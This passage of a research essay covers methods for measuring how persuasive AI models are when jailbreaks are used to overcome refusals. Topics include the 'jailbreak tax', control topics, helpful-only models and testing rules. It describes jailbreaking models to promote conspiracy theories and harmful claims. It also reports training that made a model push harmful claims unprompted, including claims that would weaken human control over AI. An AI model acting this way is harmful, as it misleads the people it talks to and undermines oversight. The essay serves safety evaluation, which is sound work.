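An average persuasion score combines conversations in which the model made an attempt with conversations in which it didn't:

score = a × E(attempt) + (1 − a) × E(no attempt)

Here, a is the attempt rate, E(attempt) is the average change in belief when the model argues for its assigned side, and E(no attempt) is the average change when it doesn't.

Study 3 by Costello and colleagues provides all the numbers for a worked example. The researchers told standard GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. That is closer to the opposite of a jailbreak, but the arithmetic is the same. GPT-4o made an attempt in 85.2% of the conversations. Belief rose by 4.55 points on average across all of them, but fell by 14.4 points in those without an attempt. So

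E(attempt) = (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

In Study 2, where GPT-4o could invent evidence, it raised belief by 11.9 points. Judging by the overall scores, the accuracy rule cost the model 62% of its persuasiveness. Judging by the attempts, it cost only about a third. Roughly half of the 7.4-point drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, and the other half came from weaker arguments. (This treats every Study 2 conversation as an attempt, which is nearly true.)

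The estimate for the conversations without an attempt is rough, because there were only about 60 of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21.0 points to a fall of 7.8. But these conversations make up only 15% of the total, so E(attempt) varies only from 6.7 to 9.0 across that interval.

The formula can also reveal mistakes. An earlier version of the same paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described the attempts in Study 3 as 67% less effective than in Study 2. If that were right, the attempts would have raised belief by about 4 points and the overall score would have been near 1, but that version reported 4.83. Its figures imply that attempts raised belief by about 8.1 points, or 68% of the Study 2 effect, so 67% was evidently the share of the effect that remained. The current version gives that share as 64%.

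Dividing the overall score by the attempt rate works only if conversations without an attempt leave beliefs unchanged, which is plausible for a short refusal but not for a debunking. In Study 3, this method gives 5.3 points instead of 7.8. For GPT-5.2 in Study 4, it gives −14.0/0.214, or about −65 points, which is absurd because every participant started between 25 and 75.

Survey researchers use a more formal version of the shortcut to estimate how a message affects people who took it in. Nakamura and Imai (2026) object in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* that people who fail a comprehension question may still have learned something from the message, in which case dividing by the pass rate wrongly attributes the whole effect to those who passed.

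### Why dropping the failures can mislead

An evaluator with the full data can skip the formula and average the results from the conversations that contain an attempt. That average is accurate for those conversations, but comparing it with another model's can mislead, because the two models may have made attempts on different claims.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same problem in medical trials. A treatment that improves survival can save more frail patients than the control does. The treated survivors may then be frailer on average, so comparing only the survivors can make a good treatment look harmful.

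A jailbreak can do the same to arguments. In a hypothetical test, half the claims are mild and half are extreme. The model moves belief by 14 points when it argues for the mild claims and by 6 when it argues for the extreme ones. The standard model argues only for the mild claims, so its attempts average 14 points. The jailbroken model argues for all of them and averages 10. The apparent jailbreak tax is 29%, although the jailbreak hasn't weakened any of the arguments.

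The error can also make a jailbreak look better than it is. If one jailbreak gets the model to attempt persuasion only on mild claims and another gets it to attempt persuasion on every claim, the less successful jailbreak will seem to produce better arguments.

Costello and colleagues dealt with this by giving each conversation in Study 3 two labels. The first recorded whether GPT-4o tried to argue for its assigned side, and the second recorded whether it would have tried if assigned the opposite side. The second label doesn't require another participant, because the judge model assesses only the first reply and the participant writes the opening description before learning which side the model will take.

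They could then take the promotion conversations in which GPT-4o complied and compare them with the debunking conversations in which it would also have complied if told to promote the theory. Both groups contain the kinds of theory that GPT-4o will promote.

In the earlier version of the paper, promotion moved belief by 3.2 points less than debunking in this matched comparison (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1). Comparing the attempts in that version without matching gives almost the same gap, with about 8.1 points for promotion and 11.2 for debunking. Selection therefore seems to have had little effect on the gap in this case. The researchers label every Study 3 result exploratory because they didn't register the study separately in advance.

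An evaluator could use the same method in a jailbreak test. The standard and jailbroken models would each write a first reply to every participant's opening message, and the comparison would include only participants for whom both models made an attempt. Generating several first replies per participant would be safer, because a model may comply on one run and refuse on the next.

Matching can't help with claims that the standard model always refuses to defend, and those are usually the reason for using a jailbreak.

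### When the attempt labels are wrong

All of these calculations rely on a judge model to identify which conversations contain an attempt. The effect of its errors depends on the attempt rate.

Suppose a model raises belief by 12 points when it makes an attempt and lowers it by 14 when it doesn't, and the judge mislabels one conversation in ten of each kind. The table shows what the evaluator would estimate.

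| True attempt rate | Average for conversations labelled as attempts | Average for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +11.3 | −6.0 |
| 20% | +4.0 | −13.3 |

Labelling errors matter little after a jailbreak that almost always works, but they seriously bias the estimate for a model that rarely complies. At an 80% attempt rate, the estimate for attempts is only slightly too low. At 20%, nearly a third of the conversations labelled as attempts aren't attempts, and the estimate is a third of the true value.

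Nakamura and Imai show how to correct for such errors using three separate checks of the same thing. Even if no single check is accurate, their method can estimate the share of people who actually took in a message and, under further assumptions, the message's effect on them. The main condition is that errors in one check are unrelated to errors in the others.

A judge model, a stance check that isn't given the assigned side, and a human reader would probably come closer to meeting the requirement than three judge models, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The method also assumes that the message has no average effect on people who wouldn't take it in under either condition. Debunking by the model would violate that assumption, so the method would need some adaptation.

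Requiring a conversation to pass every check isn't a good alternative. In an experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalysed, participants read tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% answered each question correctly on the first try, but only 66% answered all three correctly. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had taken in the tips.

### Measuring the loss on control topics

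After separating out the attempts, the evaluator still has to measure how much weaker they are than the model's normal arguments. The standard model refuses to argue for harmful claims, so it provides no normal arguments for comparison there. The evaluator can instead make the comparison on a control topic, a harmless claim that the model will argue for without a jailbreak.

The evaluator randomly assigns participants to one of three groups. One group discusses control topics with the standard model, another discusses the same topics with the jailbroken model, and the third discusses harmful claims with the jailbroken model. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of comparing Studies 1 and 2, which recruited their participants separately.

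These scores are invented.

| Topic | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Control topics | 10 | 7 |
| Harmful claims | unknown, because the model refuses | 6 |

The jailbreak tax is

tax = 1 − (control score with the jailbreak / control score without it) = 1 − 7/10 = 30%.

To estimate the missing score, the evaluator must assume how the loss carries over to harmful claims. If the jailbreak removes the same share of the effect on every topic, the corrected score is 6/0.7, or about 8.6 points. If it removes the same number of points, the corrected score is 6 + 3, or 9.

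These results are close only because the observed score of 6 is close to the control score under the jailbreak, which is 7. The choice of assumption matters much more when the two scores are further apart.

| Observed score on harmful claims | Corrected for a proportional loss | Corrected for a fixed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 21.4 | 18 |

A proportional loss is more plausible if the jailbreak makes the model leave out part of its case, for instance by shortening every reply. Leaving out a third of a weak case reduces the effect by fewer points than leaving out a third of a strong one. A fixed loss would make sense if the jailbreak added something that lowers the effect by about the same amount on any topic, perhaps a disclaimer that makes the model seem less trustworthy. A fixed loss is implausible when the model has little effect to begin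 with, because an argument that would move people by 1 point can't lose 3 points unless it starts to push them the other way.

The scores in these formulas should be averages over attempts only. Suppose the jailbroken model makes an attempt in 80% of the harmful conversations, raising belief by an average of 6 points, and lowers belief by 6 points in the rest. Its overall score would be 3.6. Correcting that score for the 30% tax would give 5.1, while correcting the attempt average would give 8.6, because the tax doesn't account for missing attempts. If the overall score were negative, a proportional correction would push it further below zero.

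Control topics are useful when a jailbreak both removes a model's restraint and makes its writing worse. In the earlier example of a cautious model, inventing evidence would have raised its persuasive effect to 14 points, but vaguer writing reduced that to 12. If the model was not holding back on the control topics before the jailbreak, its effect on them will show only the 14% loss from vaguer writing. Dividing 12 by 0.86 then recovers the effect of about 14 points.

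### Choosing control topics

The test needs participants who aren't already sure of the claim. Kowal and colleagues provide a set of 100 harmless facts, but most people already believe some of them, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. Someone who starts at 97 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 3 points. If both versions of the model push participants to the top of the scale, their scores will look similar and the loss will seem smaller than it is. Limiting the test to people who start between 25 and 75, as in the conspiracy experiments, mostly avoids this problem.

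Matters of taste, such as which food is best, leave plenty of room for persuasion but offer few facts to argue with, so tests that use them could miss damage to a model's recall or reasoning. Political and social questions are more like the harmful claims because they give the model more facts to use. The controversial set from Kowal and colleagues consists of 50 pairs of opposing statements. An evaluator could have the model argue both sides of each question so that the result doesn't depend on which side has the better case.

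The standard model may hedge on controversial questions, though. The jailbreak could then remove some of that hedging, which would offset part of any damage to the arguments and make the control tax too low. The evaluator should check that the standard model argues for nearly all of the chosen claims and adds few disclaimers.

### Where the correction fails

Harmful claims may be harder to argue for than control topics, and a jailbreak may reduce performance more on harder tasks. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the average loss was 12.0% on the recall test and 21.8% on the reasoning test. If control topics had the first loss and harmful claims the second, a true effect of 10 points on harmful claims would be measured as 7.8. Correcting for the 12% loss found on control topics would raise it to only 8.9.

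The evaluator can check whether the tax depends on difficulty by measuring it on several kinds of control topic, from easy to hard. If the tax is about the same on all of them, it is more reasonable to apply it to harmful claims. If it rises with difficulty, the average control tax is probably too small.

Leftover refusals cause another error that control topics can't detect. A partly jailbroken model might argue without caveats that cities should ban cars but keep inserting warnings when it argues that a vaccine is a plot. Those warnings lower the harmful score but don't affect the control tax, so the correction is again too small.

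Automated rewriting works especially poorly with this design. A model will usually answer a harmless request straight away, so the rewriting program has nothing to change and the measured control tax is near zero. On a harmful claim, the program might rewrite the request many times and end up with a quite different one. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would need to apply the same amount of rewriting to the control topics or use a model that refuses them.

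Most of these failures leave the corrected score too low. But a proportional correction can make the score too high if the jailbreak reduces persuasiveness more on control topics than on harmful claims. That could happen with a jailbreak-tuned model trained mostly on harmful subjects, since it might write well on those and poorly on everything else.

### A correction using published data

The conspiracy experiments come close to a control-topic design. Debunking is harmless, and the standard GPT-4o does it without refusing. Both tasks also use the participants' own theories, which removes some of the difference in subject matter.

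The jailbroken model's debunking effect was 12.1 points, about 6% lower than the standard model's 12.9. If jailbreaking reduced the promotion effect by the same percentage, the corrected effect would be about 14.4 points instead of the measured 13.6. If it reduced both effects by the same number of points, the corrected effect would be 14.3.

But the interval for that tax ran from a 29% loss to a 17% gain. Even if the 13.6 were exact, the corrected promotion effect could be anywhere from 11.6 to 19.1 points. The correction adds less than a point to the estimate and makes it much less precise, so an evaluator would do better to report the uncorrected 13.6 and mention the possible loss separately.

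This comparison can be checked directly, because standard GPT-4o also promoted the theories and moved belief by 11.9 points. The corrected figure is further from 11.9 than the uncorrected one. The correction may still be right, since chance or a loss of restraint could explain the gap.

### Training a model to refuse harmless topics

A stronger design would adapt the maths experiments, in which Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions and then jailbroke them. For persuasion, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

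1. Choose harmless claims and measure how far the original model moves belief when it argues for them.
2. Train a copy of the model to refuse to argue for those claims.
3. Check that the copy is still as persuasive as the original on other claims.
4. Jailbreak the copy, have it argue for the claims it now refuses, and compare its score with the original model's.

In this design, the model refuses the request without a jailbreak, so the test can reveal half-hearted compliance and off-task drift that an ordinary control topic might not reveal. The design also works with automated rewriting, and participants never have to hear a harmful argument.

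As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done this for persuasion. The comparison between Studies 1 and 2 is the nearest equivalent, but it didn't involve teaching a model to refuse anything.

The training looks practical for an open model. Nikolić and colleagues used between about 8,800 and 10,000 training examples for each subject. They also checked for side effects on other subjects. For example, after they trained one small model to refuse biology questions, its accuracy on easy competition maths fell from 88.5% to 87.0%.

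Side effects could be harder to avoid with persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on examples of harmless persuasion and then measured how often it tried to persuade people without being told to. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 59% to 72% on harmless opinions, but barely changed on controversial claims. Training on harmless topics affected how the model handled others.

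Those figures measure how often the model tried to persuade, not how well it argued. Still, they suggest a risk in removing a refusal by training the copy on examples of good persuasion. The copy could become more persuasive than the original, which would hide any damage. Training it to refuse could instead make its arguments more timid on every topic.

A simpler version uses the system prompt to ban the model from arguing for the chosen claims. The evaluator can then cancel the ban with a plain instruction and measure persuasion again. In the maths experiments, cancelling the ban restored full accuracy, so any loss under other jailbreaks had to come from the jailbreaks themselves. If doing so doesn't restore the persuasion score, the instructions in the system prompt are interfering with the arguments.

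EvilMath was made by rewording harmless maths problems to look harmful. This method is harder to apply to persuasion tests because changing the subject of a claim changes how willing people are to believe it, whereas a sum has the same answer whether it counts apples or bombs.

Even if a test of this kind is run well, its results might not apply to real safety training, which may be harder to get around than a refusal learned from a few thousand examples. A model might need a more disruptive jailbreak to defend a claim about vaccines than to defend one about parking.

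### Testing several jailbreaks

An evaluator can often avoid a large correction by finding a jailbreak that does less damage. The wording of the request also affects the damage. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking, and none was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks. An evaluator who tries only one combination of jailbreak and wording will probably miss the best one.

Testing every combination on people would be too expensive. The evaluator could start with simulated conversations, discard jailbreaks that produce few attempts to persuade or much shorter replies, and test the best few with human participants.

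Picking the highest score creates a new error, because that score is partly due to chance. Suppose five jailbreaks all have a true effect of 8 points, and the evaluator tests each on 200 people. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 17 points, each jailbreak's measured effect will typically be off by about 1.2 points. The highest of the five will be 9.4 points on average. With ten equally good jailbreaks, it would be nearly 9.9.

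The remedy is to choose the jailbreak with one set of participants and report only its result with a new set. The control topics should also be retested with new participants. If the evaluator chose the jailbreak for its low control tax, the original measurement probably underestimates that tax and would make the correction too small.

Zhu and colleagues took the best score on the same questions they used for the final result, which inflates that score. They did this both with and without a jailbreak, so much of the inflation should cancel out when they calculate the percentage lost.

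Researchers can also use several jailbreaks to test whether the loss is proportional or fixed. In another invented example, a model scores 10 on control topics without a jailbreak, 9 under a mild jailbreak and 6 under a severe one. On harmful claims, it scores 4.5 under the mild jailbreak and 3 under the severe one.

| Jailbreak | Observed score on harmful claims | Corrected for a proportional loss | Corrected for a fixed loss |
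|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Severe | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Both jailbreaks act on the same model, so a good correction should give about the same answer for each. Here the proportional correction does, unlike the fixed one. Agreement is weaker evidence for a correction than disagreement is against it, because both jailbreaks could share a problem that affects only harmful claims. With real data, random error would also make the answers hard to compare unless the groups were large.

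### How many participants?

For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × 7.85 × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of individual changes in belief and d is the smallest loss worth detecting. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

The confidence interval for promotion in Study 1 implies a standard deviation of about 17 points. The table uses 17.3, to be slightly cautious.

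| Loss to detect, in points | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 1,170 |
| 3 | about 520 |
| 5 | about 190 |

If the standard model moves belief by 10 points, a 2-point loss is a jailbreak tax of 20%. Detecting a 10% tax would take four times as many people as detecting a 20% tax.

Using debunking as the control topic would require more participants. Its standard deviation in Study 1 was about 23 or 24 points, so detecting a 2-point loss would take roughly 2,200 people per group. According to the earlier version of the paper, debunking shifted belief by at least 40 points in 16% of participants, compared with 8% for promotion. Even a few changes that large add a lot of random variation.

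Detecting a loss is also easier than correcting for it accurately. With 1,170 people in each of the three groups, the score of 6 on harmful claims would have a 95% margin of error of about 1 point, and the 30% tax would have an interval of roughly 18% to 42%. The corrected score would then be 8.6 with a margin of about 2 points, twice that of the uncorrected score. Any doubt about the proportional assumption would add to this uncertainty. A fixed correction would have a slightly smaller margin of 1.7 points.

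The proportional correction is useless if the standard model barely persuades people on the control topics. If it moved belief by only 2 points and the jailbroken model by 1.4, the tax would still be 30%, but the margin of error on that estimate would be about 60 percentage points, even with 1,170 people per group. The evaluator should therefore choose claims on which the standard model is clearly persuasive, and enough of them to generalize to other claims. Thousands of people discussing the same five claims would give a precise estimate of the tax on those five, but little evidence about the tax on others.

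## When can an evaluator do without the jailbreak?

Correcting for the damage a jailbreak does takes many participants and still leaves a wide margin of error, so evaluators have good reason to look for a test that doesn't need a jailbreak. They have four main alternatives, each with its own source of error.

| Alternative | What it removes | What can go wrong instead |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt, if the model complies | All damage from a jailbreak | The model may still hold back, or comply only on milder claims |
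| A helpful-only model | Most refusals, without a jailbreak | Its persuasive skill may differ from the released model's |
| Harmless topics or outcomes | Refusals, and the risk of harming participants | The results may not apply to harmful claims |
| Training on harmless persuasion | Some missing attempts | The training may change how well the model argues |

### When the model already complies

If a model argues for a claim when asked, evaluators have little reason to jailbreak it. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, three of the four models tried to persuade in 88% to 97% of conversations with an ordinary prompt. In the earlier example, a model raised belief by 12 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 14 when it argued against. A 97% attempt rate would reduce that model's average score by about 0.8 points, and an 88% rate by about 3.

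Compliance on one topic doesn't guarantee compliance on another. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories almost every time, but it often refused to argue for plainly harmful acts. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the model tries to argue for the exact claims in the test.

The prompt can also limit how persuasive a model is. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in one of their two conditions but told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. That is a sensible way to study how a model behaves when it isn't encouraged to manipulate, but it probably understates what the model could do for someone who doesn't mind lying. When GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, a similar rule reduced its effect by about a third.

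A model that makes an attempt every time may still hedge more than it would without safety training. Attempt rates don't measure hedging, so to detect it the evaluator would have to compare the model with a less restrained version.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model seems like the obvious solution because its developer never taught it to refuse. An evaluator who has one shouldn't add a jailbreak, because that could still damage the model's output, as it did in the long biology tasks.

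Access is the main obstacle. Developers can use these models themselves and sometimes share them with selected testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a helpful-only or base model among the versions that outside testers could use, apparently for OpenAI's GPT-5. (A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.) The same entry describes confidentiality agreements that require testers to get the company's approval before publishing results from pre-release testing.

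A helpful-only model may also differ from the released one in more than its refusals. The developer may have made it from an earlier version, or left out training that also affects tone, length and accuracy. These differences could affect persuasion a good deal, since even two public versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

Either kind of model could be more persuasive, since hedging may weaken a model's arguments or make it seem fairer. No published study seems to have compared the two on persuasion.

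A developer could make that comparison fairly easily by randomly assigning participants to one of the two versions and having both argue for the same harmless claims. If the versions were equally persuasive, the helpful-only model's score on harmful claims would be a reasonable estimate of the released model's full ability. If they weren't, the developer would at least know the size of the gap on harmless topics.

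### Harmless topics and real donations

Many evaluators avoid refusals by choosing topics that no model would refuse. In the largest recent example, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments concerned ten positions on British public policy. Participants rated their agreement before and after a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

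The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with instructions to rely on information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. To find the best amateurs, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
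|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

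In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions among people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

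### Do results on harmless topics predict harmful persuasion?

These experiments show that current models can be very persuasive without a jailbreak, but it is less clear what they imply about a model's ability to promote a dangerous claim.

There is some reason to expect the results to carry over, because participants in the policy experiments were poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners can't spot false claims about housing or tax, a model arguing for a harmful claim may not be much less persuasive for having to invent its evidence.

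Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model on British policy, and in a separate project it also raised belief in conspiracy theories the most (Study 4). This is only one point of agreement, and the two projects mostly tested different models. Still, it suggests that a test on a harmless topic could help rank models even if it can't predict their scores on a harmful one.

The case against using policy questions in place of harmful claims is stronger when the aim is to estimate the size of the effect. A policy question usually has decent evidence on both sides, and the debaters had chosen the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Even across those ten, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and harmful claims differ from policy questions far more than the policy questions differ from one another.

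People may also resist harmful claims in a way that a test on harmless topics can't measure. A few good facts may change someone's mind about an unfamiliar tax, but a person who opposes torture probably has a moral objection that facts don't address.

Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed significantly between public policy, finance and health, and between the UK, the US and India. If results from one harmless subject don't reliably apply to another, evaluators should be cautious about applying them to vaccines or violence.

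Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on behaviour. In that work, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves, instead of using the general instruction from the policy experiments.

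The donation result is weak evidence about fraud, even though the AI persuaded people to give away money. Most people probably approve of a children's charity, and the £1 was a bonus they had only just received. A fraudster also has to overcome suspicion about who is asking and why.

Better proxies copy more of the structure of the harmful situation. Akbulut and colleagues invented two investment funds for their finance studies, one stable and one risky, and had the model promote one. Participants thought they could invest a small bonus as they chose. In the health studies, the model promoted one of two invented supplements, and participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial. In both cases, the model could steer people towards a choice that might not suit them, without anyone losing their savings or taking an unsafe pill.

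An evaluator can check a proxy by using models that argue for both harmless and harmful claims without a jailbreak. If the models that score highest on the harmless claims also score highest on the harmful ones, the proxy is useful for ranking models. Predicting a model's actual score on harmful claims requires a closer match between the two sets of scores, and probably more models than any team has tested on people so far.

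### Training on harmless persuasion

An evaluator could also train a model to be more willing to persuade, using only harmless examples. *Emergent Persuasion* started with 1,294 arguments about 56 fairly uncontroversial claims, removed 280 deceptive ones, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rest.

They then gave the model the topics from the Attempt to Persuade Eval without telling it to persuade anyone.

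| Topic | Attempt rate before training | Attempt rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Statements that would weaken human control over AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The model therefore began to promote some harmful claims unprompted, although it had seen no harmful examples. The rise for conspiracy theories is large, but the rise from 0% to 4% is much weaker evidence, because that category has only 100 topics. If the model gave one reply per topic, a difference of four replies could easily be chance.

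Nobody talked to the trained model and then rated their beliefs, so the experiment measured only whether the model would try to persuade people. The model's arguments could have been better, worse or about the same.

This kind of training doesn't look like a promising replacement for a jailbreak. It raised the attempt rate by only 4 percentage points on plainly harmful acts, the topics that usually need a jailbreak. The rate might be higher if the evaluator told the model to persuade, but the experiment didn't test that.

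More extreme training had a larger effect but worse side effects. Training the same model on stereotypically evil answers raised its attempt rate on plainly harmful acts from 0% to 82%, but lowered its attempt rate on harmless facts from 91% to 6%. The drop suggests that the model had started arguing against true claims. An evaluator couldn't use harmless facts to test this model's persuasive skill, because it would rarely argue for them unless a prompt changed its behaviour.

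The finding is more useful as a warning to developers. A company that trains a model to sell products or encourage healthy habits might also make it more likely to push conspiracy theories. But the researchers tested only one small model and one set of harmless persuasion examples, and they didn't check the judge model's labels against human labels.

### What developers and government testers do

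Google DeepMind has published the most detail about how it tests for manipulation. It says it bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on human studies by Akbulut and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026). Those studies used system prompts and harmless topics, so they didn't have to overcome refusals to argue for harmful claims.

Google DeepMind compares its results with a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than material without generative AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. The model didn't reach the critical level or the lower threshold that serves as an early warning. The company calls both the level and its assessment exploratory.

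The report's summary gives a single result for manipulation, not separate figures for the model with and without safeguards. This matters because the critical level concerns a model without safeguards. Harmless topics reduce the problem because safety training has less to block, but it could still have limited the model's use of tactics such as frightening people or making false promises.

Outside testers worked with an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind judged that the final version had no material change in capability. That may well be true of capability in general, but persuasiveness can change noticeably between releases of the same model, as it did between the two GPT-4o versions.

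The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, supported the 2026 experiments on policy and donations, and several of its staff worked on them. Hackenburg and colleagues list commercial models under their public names and don't mention a helpful-only version in the main paper. The experiments were designed to compare AI with people, so we can't tell from them which versions the institute uses when it assesses models for safety.

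OpenAI and Anthropic clearly have helpful-only models or something close to them. Outside testers apparently had access to such a version of GPT-5, and the biology experiment by Zhu and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither example involves persuasion, so we can't tell from them which version either company would use to test persuasion, or whether the company would report results before and after safeguards.

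### What the EU Code requires

The European Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions.

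Signatories have to give their testing teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter's example is a helpful-only model, "if it exists", so a company apparently doesn't have to build one. Teams also need enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is.

The elicitation rules described earlier don't mention damage from jailbreaks, but an evaluator who used a clumsy jailbreak and reported the score without checking for damage would have trouble meeting them.

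A separate rule covers jailbreaks used to test safeguards. If a company's decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the company must test how well they hold up, including against jailbreaks and retraining. It must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one already judged safe are exempt. The company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so most academic researchers still won't get a helpful-only model.

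Following the Code is optional. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### When a jailbreak is still the right tool

Researchers without special access often have to choose between a jailbreak and no test. Their work is a useful check on developers. A company decides who gets its helpful-only model and may have a say over what they publish, while a researcher who jailbreaks the public version depends less on the company's cooperation. An independent estimate that is somewhat too low can still be useful if the researcher describes it as a minimum.

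A jailbroken score may underestimate a model's full ability, which is how far it could move belief if nothing held it back. But it isn't an underestimate when the question is how far misusers can get the model to move belief with the access and skill they have. Most misusers don't have a helpful-only model, so if every jailbreak available to them weakens the model's arguments, their victims will hear the weaker arguments.

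In the earlier example, a model with a true score of 15 scored only 10.5 under a jailbreak. Both numbers could be right. The 10.5 describes the risk from people who have only that jailbreak and the public version, but 15 becomes the relevant score if someone steals the model, the company publishes its weights, or somebody finds a jailbreak that doesn't degrade the model's output.

The protection from the 4.5-point gap can disappear quickly when a better jailbreak spreads. A company that relies on the gap when deciding to release a model would need to keep testing new jailbreaks for as long as the model is available.

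People who misuse models also differ in skill. A lone fraudster might copy the first jailbreak that works, while a well-funded propaganda operation could compare dozens and keep the best. An evaluator who uses a single jailbreak might overestimate how persuasive the model would be for the fraudster and underestimate how persuasive it would be for the propagandists.

The relevant score depends on how the misuser works. Someone who uses a model to write phishing emails can discard refusals and weak drafts before sending anything, so the average over all outputs understates the danger. Someone who has a model chat with victims live can't filter the model's outputs as easily. If the model refuses or warns the victim halfway through, the scam may fail, so an evaluator should include that conversation in the score.

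A misuser may not need to jailbreak a model that refuses. If one company's model refuses to promote a conspiracy theory and another's agrees, it is easier to use the one that agrees. The stricter model's jailbroken score then matters mainly if that model, even when degraded by the jailbreak, would be more persuasive than the models that comply without one.
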